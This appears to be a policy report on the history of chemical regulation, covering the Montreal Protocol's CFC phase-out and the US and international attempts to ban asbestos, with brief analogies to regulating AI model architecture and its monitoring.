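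American consumers started boycotting CFC sprays, and companies such as SC Johnson advertised alternatives. Nearly every American company had switched by the time the United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978. The switch was easy because pumps, sticks and hydrocarbon propellants could replace CFCs at the same cost or less. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and cosmetic and household sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances in 1987.

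The aerosol ban didn't cover refrigeration, foam or solvents. The EPA proposed a freeze on these uses in 1980, but American industry blocked it. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone above Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981, an "ozone hole" that no one had predicted.

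In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. Scientists did not establish that CFCs were causing the ozone hole until March 1988, so the signatories acted on a plausible theory and the sight of a hole whose cause was still disputed. They had weaker evidence than the EPA had about lead in 1985, but much better evidence than anyone has about hidden AI reasoning.

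Luck may also have played a part. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) relies on the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Benedick thought the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his administration who opposed the deal. Britain, the main European opponent, had just handed over the presidency of the European Community, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead for Europe.

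### How the limits tightened

The 1987 agreement covered only CFCs and halons, which are bromine compounds used to put out fires. Its members tightened it twice within five years. Developed countries had to meet these limits:

| Agreement | CFCs | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, cut of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | Halons frozen from 1992 |
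| London, 1990 | Cut of 50% from 1995 and 85% from 1997, none from 2000 | No halons or carbon tetrachloride from 2000, no methyl chloroform from 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cut of 75% from 1994, none from 1996 | No halons from 1994, and no carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform from 1996. Caps on the weaker substitutes called HCFCs and on the pesticide methyl bromide |

The limits apply to production and consumption, and the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Governments could check these figures because only a few companies made the chemicals, whereas measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators would have been impractical. The treaty also weights each CFC by the damage it does to the ozone layer, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. Countries can make whichever cuts are cheapest, as long as the weighted total stays within the limit.

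The treaty is easy to tighten. Members can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which binds all of them about six months later without further approval from their parliaments. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 2016 members had made six adjustments and five amendments.

Panels of experts advise the protocol's members on how fast they can phase out the chemicals. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, organised the first four panels in 1988 to cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The last two later merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Tolba wanted people from industry and the armed forces on the technology panel, particularly from organisations that had promised to stop using the chemicals. The panels published their findings without political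 censorship.

The phase-out of halons is a good example of how the panels helped. Experts on the halon committee worked out that 90% of emissions came from testing equipment and training firefighters, which could be done without halon. Electronics specialists showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most computer rooms. Members then agreed to end halon production in 1994, two years before CFCs. A regulator without such expertise would have found it hard to challenge an industry that said it had no alternative.

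Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person got about ten more years to comply, so most of their CFC use had to end by 2010. In 1990 members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $500,000 on new equipment but would save $100,000 on chemicals, the fund would cover the remaining $400,000. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined within two years of the fund's creation.

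Members still have to negotiate the fund every three years. The expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, little more than half of the panel's lower estimate. Nearly half of the $695 million was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the total adequate.

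The treaty allows exemptions for essential uses. Under a test that members adopted in 1992, a use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no acceptable alternative exists. A government applies for a specific quantity, the experts review the request, and the members decide. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, because drug companies had to develop new propellants and prove that they were safe. The last CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2013.

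### Why countries joined

The ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing to preserve it, so each government would prefer others to bear the cost. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that, in standard models, countries sign environmental treaties only when cooperation is easy, so the treaties achieve little that wouldn't have happened anyway. Barrett later argued that the Montreal Protocol escaped this problem by restricting trade. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that neither joined the treaty nor followed its rules, or buy products containing CFCs from them.

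A simple game with ten identical countries shows how this works. A country that phases out CFCs loses 5 points but gives every country, including itself, 1 point of protection. Each country also earns 1 point from trading refrigerators and similar goods with each of the other nine. The table shows what one country gets from joining or staying out, depending on how many others have joined.

| Others in the treaty | Free trade: join | Free trade: stay out | Trade limits: join | Trade limits: stay out |
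|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

With free trade, a country always gets 4 more points by staying out of the treaty. So every country stays out and gets 9 points, although each would get 14 if they all joined. With trade limits, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. Once seven countries have joined, each remaining country does better by joining too. The last country outside would have nobody to trade with and would get 9 points instead of the 14 it would get by joining.

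Limits on trade with non-members also make joining less attractive for the first few countries, because they lose most of their trading partners. The Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it.

The threat to restrict trade also has to be credible, since members lose trade too when they shut a country out. Barrett argued that members had good reason to carry it out. Without the trade limits, CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have undercut the members' own companies and reversed their reductions in CFCs.

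Barrett's argument fits what happened fairly well. Nearly all the large producers signed at the start, and much of the CFC use in developing countries was in factories that made goods for export. In Thailand, for example, companies found that multinationals making products for export accounted for 80 to 90% of ozone-depleting solvent use. Such a country had a lot to lose if it could no longer sell to rich countries.

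Trade limits don't fully explain why countries joined the treaty. The EPA estimated at the time that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion even if no other country followed, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The United States therefore didn't need the threat of trade limits to join. China and India joined after the Multilateral Fund had been set up, and it is hard to say how much the money influenced them and how much the threat of trade limits did.

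Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. They dropped the idea in 1993 as impractical, because customs officers can't tell which solvent a factory used. A trade rule about AI architecture would have a similar problem, since a model's answers don't show what design produced them.

### Did the substitutes come first?

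The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it advertised that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harming people's health by depleting ozone. DuPont and other manufacturers also began looking for substitutes.

Chemists knew what kind of molecule could replace a CFC. It had to evaporate and condense at about the same temperatures, so they needed a similar molecule with less chlorine. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists had been patenting compounds like these since the 1930s.

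Manufacturers didn't know how toxic many of the potential CFC substitutes were, how they would behave in existing equipment or how to make them cheaply in bulk. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them at that price without regulation. When regulation began to look unlikely around 1981, the companies ended their research programmes.

DuPont changed its position in two steps. The first came in September 1986, when it and the American industry's lobby group announced support for an international limit on CFCs. American producers feared that their government would regulate alone, as it had with aerosols, and leave European competitors free to sell. DuPont also said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had a research plan rather than finished products, and it still opposed a complete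 phase-out.

The second step came in March 1988. Three US senators had asked DuPont to honour its 1975 promise, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

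Whether substitutes were available in 1987 depends on the use:

| Use | Alternatives in 1987 |
|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Already on sale, often at a lower price |
| Foam food packaging | Makers could stop using CFCs within about a year, partly by switching to HCFC-22 |
| Car air conditioning | HFC-134a was a known candidate, but no one produced it commercially |
| Circuit-board cleaning | No widely accepted replacement for the solvent CFC-113 |

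A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 thought the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. It also found that capturing and recycling the existing chemicals would be cheaper and quicker.

Dugoua tested the claim that substitutes came first by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate chemicals. The number of patents was flat until 1987, then climbed steeply. Other things might have caused this, such as a general boom in chemical research, so Dugoua compared the candidates with industrial chemicals that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. Relative to these, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

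The gradual rise in patents suggests that companies weren't just patenting earlier research they had kept secret. If they had been, they would have rushed to file as soon as the treaty made their inventions valuable, before a competitor could, but the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the rise either, because patents also increased for chemicals that weren't used in consumer products.

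The treaty may deserve less credit for the rise in patents than the 400% figure suggests, because the rise also followed the scientific findings and DuPont's announcement of March 1988. The findings and the announcement probably encouraged research mainly by making a full ban more likely, so the evidence still supports the view that regulation drove the research.

The patents also cover only part of what replaced CFCs. According to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting substances switched to HFCs and related chemicals. The other 85% ended because people adopted a different kind of technology, contained and reused the chemicals, or did without the product. These solutions included new ones as well as old ones such as pump sprays.

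The popular story is right about aerosols and mostly wrong about refrigerants and solvents. Dugoua argues that the 1987 treaty required what industry thought it could achieve with enough investment. Because the target was modest but binding, companies invested, and their research made further cuts cheaper. Governments could then agree to a full ban. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that governments can start to require a safer design before it is finished. But AI developers would need something like the chemical companies' short list of promising candidates, and a way to test whether each one works.

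### How electronics companies replaced their solvent

Soldering components onto a circuit board leaves a residue from the flux that helps the solder stick. In the 1980s manufacturers washed this off with CFC-113. Customers' contracts included military specifications that required ozone-depleting chemicals for many products. This lock-in meant a supplier could not simply switch, even if it had found something better.

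At a January 1988 conference on CFC alternatives, the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaning method that worked as well as CFC-113. The conference drew more than a thousand people, many of them hoping to supply the new market. AT&T and other electronics companies, including Nortel and Seiko Epson, then began pledging to stop using CFC solvents altogether. The US Department of Defense dropped specifications that required these solvents and joined a committee to approve alternatives.

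With the EPA's help, AT&T and Nortel set up the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection to develop and share alternatives. One result was soldering that needs no cleaning. Part of the idea came from engineers at Ford's factory in São Paulo, who had made a flux from local plants that was less corrosive after heating than the usual pine-based kind. Members of the cooperative also told suppliers that they would buy only parts made without ozone-depleting substances, and offered to help pay for the change.

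Competitors shared this technology because they sold telephones and computers, and none of them expected to win customers by having a better way to clean circuit boards. They also had many of the same suppliers. AI companies have less reason to cooperate over architecture, because it affects how well their main product works.

American law required labels on products made with ozone-depleting chemicals, but electronics companies complained that they couldn't trace thousands of components. The EPA quietly agreed not to enforce the rule against them in exchange for their campaign to remove the chemicals from the supply chain. Andersen and colleagues present this bargain as a success, and it may have been, but this part of the cooperation looks less admirable because the public lost information that the law required.

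Large customers helped with refrigerants too. Carmakers jointly announced that they would use HFC-134a as soon as it became available, although regulators had not finished approving it and no factory was producing it commercially. This commitment gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants well before the treaty would have forced them to.

### HCFCs, HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The first widely used chemical substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). They break down sooner than CFCs and do much less damage to ozone, but they still contain chlorine, so negotiators treated them as a temporary measure. The Copenhagen agreement capped them and required developed countries to cut HCFC use by 99.5% by 2020 and end it by 2030. In 2007 members raised the cut due in 2010 from 65% to 75% and moved the phase-out in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small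 allowance for servicing old equipment.

HFCs, the next substitutes, do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. By 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Members responded with the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty beyond ozone-depleting chemicals to cover HFCs. They chose a phase-down rather than a full phase-out because some uses still had no good alternative.

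The amendment seems to be working so far. Worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. allAfrica reported that 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment by November 2026.

HCFCs and HFCs are both regrettable substitutes, but switching to them wasn't necessarily a mistake. CFC-12 warms the climate about six times as much as the same weight of HCFC-22, so replacing one with the other helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. The real failure was taking so long to limit HFCs. The climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975 that CFCs were greenhouse gases, which was good reason to check related chemicals. Members agreed to limit HFCs only 41 years later, after companies had built a new industry around them. The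 treaty's strength was that members could add a substitute to the list of controlled chemicals without negotiating a new treaty.

### Exemptions that lasted

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill worms, weeds and fungi, especially before planting strawberries and tomatoes. It also destroys ozone. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but the Protocol's members allowed "critical use" exemptions where growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and a ban would seriously disrupt the market.

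The exemption test for methyl bromide was much easier to pass than the one for inhalers, which was based on health, safety and the functioning of society. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to about 37% of the methyl bromide it had used in 1991. It then kept applying for smaller amounts, and Californian strawberry growers used the exemption until 2016. The wording of an exemption matters a great deal because an industry can nearly always argue that the alternative costs too much.

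Another exemption, for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, has no end date. This treatment kills pests in traded goods such as timber and fruit. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the treaty's main scientific review, estimates that if emissions from this treatment stopped, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level two years sooner.

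The largest gap may be the exemption for feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, such as plastics. The treaty doesn't limit them, on the assumption that only about 0.5% escapes. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. The 2022 assessment had already estimated that eliminating feedstock emissions would bring the return to the 1980 level forward by almost four years.

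### The illegal CFC-11

The most serious known violation of the treaty came to light in May 2018. For about a decade, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make insulating foam, but scientists discovered from air measurements that someone was still making it.

Sunlight destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. If the total amount and its rate of destruction are known, then:

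emissions = amount destroyed + change in the total

Suppose the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of an ozone-depleting chemical and loses 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have been 55,000 tonnes. Such emissions are normal, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades. But if the total later falls by only 30,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to 70,000 tonnes, when they should be shrinking as old equipment disappears.

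Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Changes in how air moves through the stratosphere could have caused part of the slowdown, so the team looked for other evidence that emissions had risen. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which suggested a source in the north. Air samples from Hawaii with extra CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases typical of East Asia.

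Researchers then looked for the region where the factories were. Monitoring stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. A second team used weather models to trace where that air had been, and reported in 2019 that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained about half of the global increase. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, many of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

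China increased inspections, and emissions fell substantially after 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). But the violation had lasted several years before anyone noticed it, and the 2022 assessment could not establish whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. Many parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough to locate a source of emissions. In November 2026, members discussed building more stations but could not agree on how to run them or on new measures against illegal trade.

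A similar gap exists for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Emissions are up to eight times what scientists would expect from the controls that countries report. Scientists can check these reports by measuring the atmosphere. AI regulators would have no comparable check, because a company can train and run a model without leaving any trace of its architecture that outsiders can measure.

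### When the ozone layer will recover

Ozone-depleting substances stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. If countries keep to the treaty, NOAA expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2040 on average across the rest of the world. These dates come from the 2022 assessment. The full version of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of 2026.

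The ozone hole varies from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026) reports that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere had held the same amount of ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000, and that the ozone layer is still on course to recover later this century.

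## Asbestos: a ban struck down in court and blocked abroad

Asbestos is a group of natural mineral fibres that resist fire and most solvents. Manufacturers put it in insulation, cement pipe, roofing and brakes. People who breathe in the fibres can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or cancers such as mesothelioma, which attacks the lining around the lungs or abdomen. About 70 countries have banned asbestos. The United States tried to ban it in 1989, but a court struck down the ban. The next US ban, in 2024, covers only chrysotile, or white asbestos.

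### Why a known hazard stayed on the market

According to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a legal history based partly on the EPA's archives, evidence of cancer among American asbestos workers began to emerge in the 1930s, and scientists broadly agreed on the danger by the 1960s. But asbestos-related diseases usually take decades to appear, so companies could sell asbestos for years before the people it harmed fell ill.

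The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 also favoured products already on sale. The EPA had to review new chemicals before they reached the market, but tens of thousands of existing ones, including asbestos, could stay unless the agency showed that they posed an "unreasonable risk". An AI law that exempted existing architectures would give them the same advantage over safer new ones.

American use of asbestos fell steeply anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 60,000 in 1989. Workplace limits became stricter, and sick workers sued. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an insulation worker's claim against the manufacturers. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, credits that case with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Lawsuits did much to phase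 out asbestos, but only after people had fallen ill, so they would be a poor tool against harms that are only predicted.

### The 1989 ban

The EPA announced in 1979 that it intended to act on asbestos and took ten years to finish the rule. It banned nearly all asbestos products in three stages:

| From | Main products |
|---|---|
| August 1990 | Flooring, clothing, roofing felt, flat and corrugated sheet, pipeline wrap, and any new uses |
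| August 1993 | Most brakes and other friction products |
| August 1996 | Replacement brakes, cement pipe, shingles and coatings |

Companies could apply for more time if no substitute appeared. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it gave less weight to later benefits. It put the cost at $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

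### *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*

Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit unanimously struck down most of the ban. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Jerry Smith (1991) accepted that asbestos was dangerous. The deciding issue was whether a milder rule would have been enough, whereas the companies in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* had argued about how much proof of harm the agency needed.

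TSCA required the EPA to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements" and listed the agency's options, from a total ban down to warning labels and notices. Smith read this to mean that the EPA had to decide how much risk was acceptable, then estimate the costs and benefits of each option, working up the list from the mildest. It could impose a ban only if nothing milder would reduce the risk to that level.

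The EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation under TSCA and no asbestos production. It reasoned that only a ban would be enough because no level of exposure was free of risk. Smith answered that Congress hadn't asked for zero risk.

The EPA expected its ban on brakes and similar products to save about 102 lives. The manufacturers argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure by as much as 90%. If they were right and deaths fell in proportion, controls would save about 92 of those lives, and a ban would save only ten more. The EPA doubted that employers would follow such rules, but Smith said the agency had to assume reasonable enforcement. That requirement makes a ban hard to justify, because workplace controls tend to be less effective in practice than they are assumed to be.

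The average cost per life also concealed large differences between products:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Total cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.3 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

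Brakes and other friction products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, at a much lower cost per life. In the 1990s the EPA adopted a value of about $4.8 million per death prevented. At that value, the ban as a whole was roughly worth its cost, but the ban on pipe clearly wasn't. Smith pointed out that over 13 years, toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

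Some of the EPA's methods made the ban look worse than it was. The agency counted only deaths prevented by 2000 and called any later ones "unquantified benefits", although a 20-year-old starting work in 1991 would be at risk for decades. Other methods made the ban look better. The EPA discounted future benefits by 3% a year, but only up to the date of exposure, as if the worker died that day. If the worker dies 30 years later, discounting to the date of death would reduce the benefit's weight by almost 60%. After the public hearings ended, the agency also used exposure figures from similar jobs, which raised its estimate of lives saved for gaskets from 7 to 32, and manufacturers never got a chance to challenge those figures.

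### The substitutes' own risks

The EPA had refused to weigh the harm that asbestos substitutes might cause. It argued that action on a serious, well-known danger shouldn't wait for a study of every replacement. Smith replied that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it.

The most likely replacement for asbestos-cement pipe was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, a human carcinogen. In a separate proceeding, the EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, while the pipe ban was supposed to save three or four lives in 13 years. Most of those deaths would have occurred with or without the ban, and the EPA thought strict controls could reduce them to one a year, but it had not properly compared the risks of PVC with those of asbestos-cement pipe.

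Replacement brakes raised a different concern. Nearly all new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes, but engineers had designed older cars' brakes around asbestos, which is a form of lock-in. An engineering study for the EPA couldn't establish that substitutes would stop those cars safely, and a co-author warned that extra crashes could outweigh the health benefits.

The court required the EPA to respond when someone produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, but not to test every possible substitute. That is a reasonable safeguard against replacing one hazard with another, but it also gives an industry a reason to pay for studies of its competitors' products. Smith also accepted that a ban can force companies to invent substitutes, though he wanted a stronger case for banning products that had none.

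### Was the law to blame?

The court left the EPA with a ban on new uses and on products that had already disappeared from the market. The agency didn't reissue the rest of the rule, and for the next 25 years it didn't try to ban another existing chemical under the same section of TSCA. Many officials and campaigners concluded that bans were impossible under a law that required a cost-benefit case.

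Rothschild disagrees and argues that the EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had. The archives show a long fight with the White House budget office over whether the EPA or OSHA, the workplace safety agency, should handle asbestos. The EPA also refused to quantify many of the health benefits.

The ruling partly supports this view, since Smith complained about benefits that the EPA could easily have counted. But better figures alone wouldn't have satisfied the least-burdensome test, which also required estimates for every milder option. The EPA's decision to give up is harder to blame on the law, because the agency could have tried again with a narrower ban on asbestos brakes in new cars. Smith had written that such a ban appeared reasonable and might survive if the agency first considered the alternatives.

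### The case for controlled use

Asbestos producers have long argued that governments should control how people use chrysotile rather than ban it. Chrysotile has curly fibres, which the lungs clear faster than the straight, needle-like fibres of the other types, called amphiboles. The producers attribute most past disease to amphiboles and to very dusty work such as spraying insulation. Modern products bind chrysotile in cement. The producers say the remaining risk is too small to detect if workers cut the cement wet, wear masks and keep dust below a strict limit. They add that the substitutes are less well studied and that poor countries need cheap pipes and roofs.

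They are right that chrysotile is less likely to cause mesothelioma than other types of asbestos. In 2000 the British researchers John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton estimated that exposure to chrysotile causes about a hundredth as much mesothelioma as the same exposure to brown asbestos, and about a five-hundredth as much as blue. The difference for lung cancer is smaller and less certain. Textile workers in South Carolina who handled almost only chrysotile had clearly raised rates of lung cancer, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies every type of asbestos as a human carcinogen.

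Strict dust limits don't remove the risk either. In 1994 OSHA lowered its limit to 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, less than a hundredth of the 1971 limit. The agency estimated that a working lifetime at the new limit would still cause about three extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. It extrapolated from much heavier exposures, often to mixed fibres, so the true figure for chrysotile could be lower.

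The more serious, practical problem is that a factory can control its dust, but builders and mechanics later saw, drill and demolish the products, often without knowing they contain asbestos. Many of the countries that still use chrysotile also have few inspectors. An AI company that kept a hard-to-read architecture and added monitoring would be relying on a form of controlled use. Safety would depend on everyone who ran the model keeping the monitoring in place, which would be especially hard to ensure if anyone could download the model.

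### Europe's bans and the WTO case

European governments instead began with national restrictions and bans. Denmark and Sweden restricted asbestos early, and the Netherlands, Italy and Germany banned it in the early 1990s. France followed in January 1997. A 1999 European Union directive then required every member state to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile by 1 January 2005. Many members already had national bans, so their companies had little reason to oppose a common one.

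The directive made an exception for existing chlorine plants that used asbestos diaphragms. These plants run an electric current through salt water to make chlorine and caustic soda, and the diaphragm keeps the two apart. The exception worked like an essential-use exemption and lasted until mid-2025, 20 years after the main deadline.

Canada, then a major exporter of chrysotile, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1998. WTO rules bar countries from treating imports worse than "like" domestic products, but they allow measures necessary to protect health. Canada argued that the ban was unnecessary because controlled use would protect people with less disruption to trade.

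A WTO panel ruled in 2000 that cement products with asbestos and those with substitute fibres were alike, but that the health exception justified France's ban. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban on stronger grounds. It held that the health risk was relevant to whether the products were alike, and that Canada hadn't proved they were. It also held that France could choose its own level of protection. France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos disease, and controlled use would have allowed some of that spread to continue.

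The American and WTO judges both asked whether a milder measure than a ban would have worked. The EPA had to accept some risk and show that every milder option would leave more than that. France could aim to stop the risk altogether, which controlled use could not do. A law on AI architecture would face the question of whether monitoring would be enough, and the answer would depend heavily on who set the acceptable level of risk.

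### The Rotterdam veto

The Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires exporters of a listed chemical to have the importing country's informed consent. Listing a chemical does not ban it, as several delegates stressed in the United Nations' *Draft report of the Conference of the Parties to the Rotterdam Convention* (2025).

The treaty's members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing. But they can add a chemical only by consensus, so a single objection can block a listing. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, can tighten its schedules by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Canada, Russia, India and four other countries blocked the chrysotile listing in 2006. In 2011 the objectors were Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, after its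 last asbestos mines had stopped production, but other countries continued to object.

Attempts to change the voting rule also failed. In 2017 pro-asbestos governments blocked a proposal, backed by trade unions, to allow listing by a 75% vote, according to the campaigning magazine *Hazards*. In 2023 Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan opposed the listing, according to Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled*. That year supporters also proposed a second list for chemicals that had failed to win consensus, which would bind only countries that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the required three-quarters majority.

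Six countries opposed listing chrysotile at the latest conference, in Geneva in 2025, according to IISD's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Kazakhstan also proposed dropping any agenda item that members hadn't settled after three meetings. It later withdrew the proposal, which could have ended discussion of chrysotile. The next conference is tentatively due to open in Panama City on 19 April 2027.

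The veto has probably done less damage than the length of the dispute suggests, because any country can still ban asbestos imports on its own. It most harms countries with little capacity to assess chemicals, because they would benefit most from the treaty's information.

### The 2016 reform and the 2024 rule

Congress amended TSCA in 2016. It removed the least-burdensome requirement and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, though the agency still had to consider them when choosing how to restrict the chemical. The chemical industry accepted a stronger law partly because states had passed more than 1,100 chemical laws, and manufacturers wanted uniform national rules. In return, Democrats agreed to limit the states' powers. Rothschild considers this a bad bargain because it didn't fix the EPA's failure to measure health benefits properly.

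In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that American companies were still known to import. It set separate deadlines:

| Use | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Importing asbestos for chlorine plants | May 2024 |
| Replacement car brakes, oilfield brake blocks and some gaskets | November 2024 |
| Most sheet gaskets | May 2026 |
| Sheet gaskets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment | May 2029 |
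| Asbestos diaphragms in chlorine plants | May 2029, with extensions to 2032 and 2036 for companies converting several plants |

Eight American chlorine plants still used asbestos diaphragms. The EPA first proposed giving them two years to stop, but replacing the equipment takes longer, and water companies need chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The rule lets a company that converts several plants to membranes do so one after another, with five years for the first, eight for the second and twelve for the third. The membranes contain PFAS, a group of chemicals that persist in the environment, so the switch may turn out to be another partly regrettable substitution. The rule doesn't cover asbestos already in buildings.

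Both sides challenged the rule. Industry groups said it went too far, while the Steelworkers' union and health campaigners said it left too many people unprotected. The cases ended up in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had struck down the 1989 ban.

In June 2025 the Trump administration told the court that it would reconsider the rule. About three weeks later it abandoned that plan and said it would look into issuing guidance instead, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. By May 2026 the industry coalition had dropped one of its three claims because its members were already complying with the requirement it challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

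On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge because none of the groups had shown standing, the right to sue. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, found that the industry associations' opening brief had not identified any of their members or explained how the ban harmed them. Gelman notes that the union hadn't named any exposed workers. A firefighters' union had filed evidence on time, including data that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the court considered the extra risk from a weaker rule too speculative. People who challenge an AI rule as too weak could face the same difficulty, because they would be complaining of a risk rather than an injury.

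The 2024 ban therefore stands, but the court never decided whether it was lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rule prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and allowed the rest under strict controls. Engelhardt called the two rules similar but declined to discuss what the earlier decision might mean for future cases.

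## Single-hull oil tankers: a required change of design

A single-hull oil tanker has one layer of steel between its cargo and the sea. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the United States required tankers in its waters to have two layers, and an international agreement followed. Tankers stayed in use, but governments changed how shipyards built them, much as a rule on AI architecture would change how developers build models.

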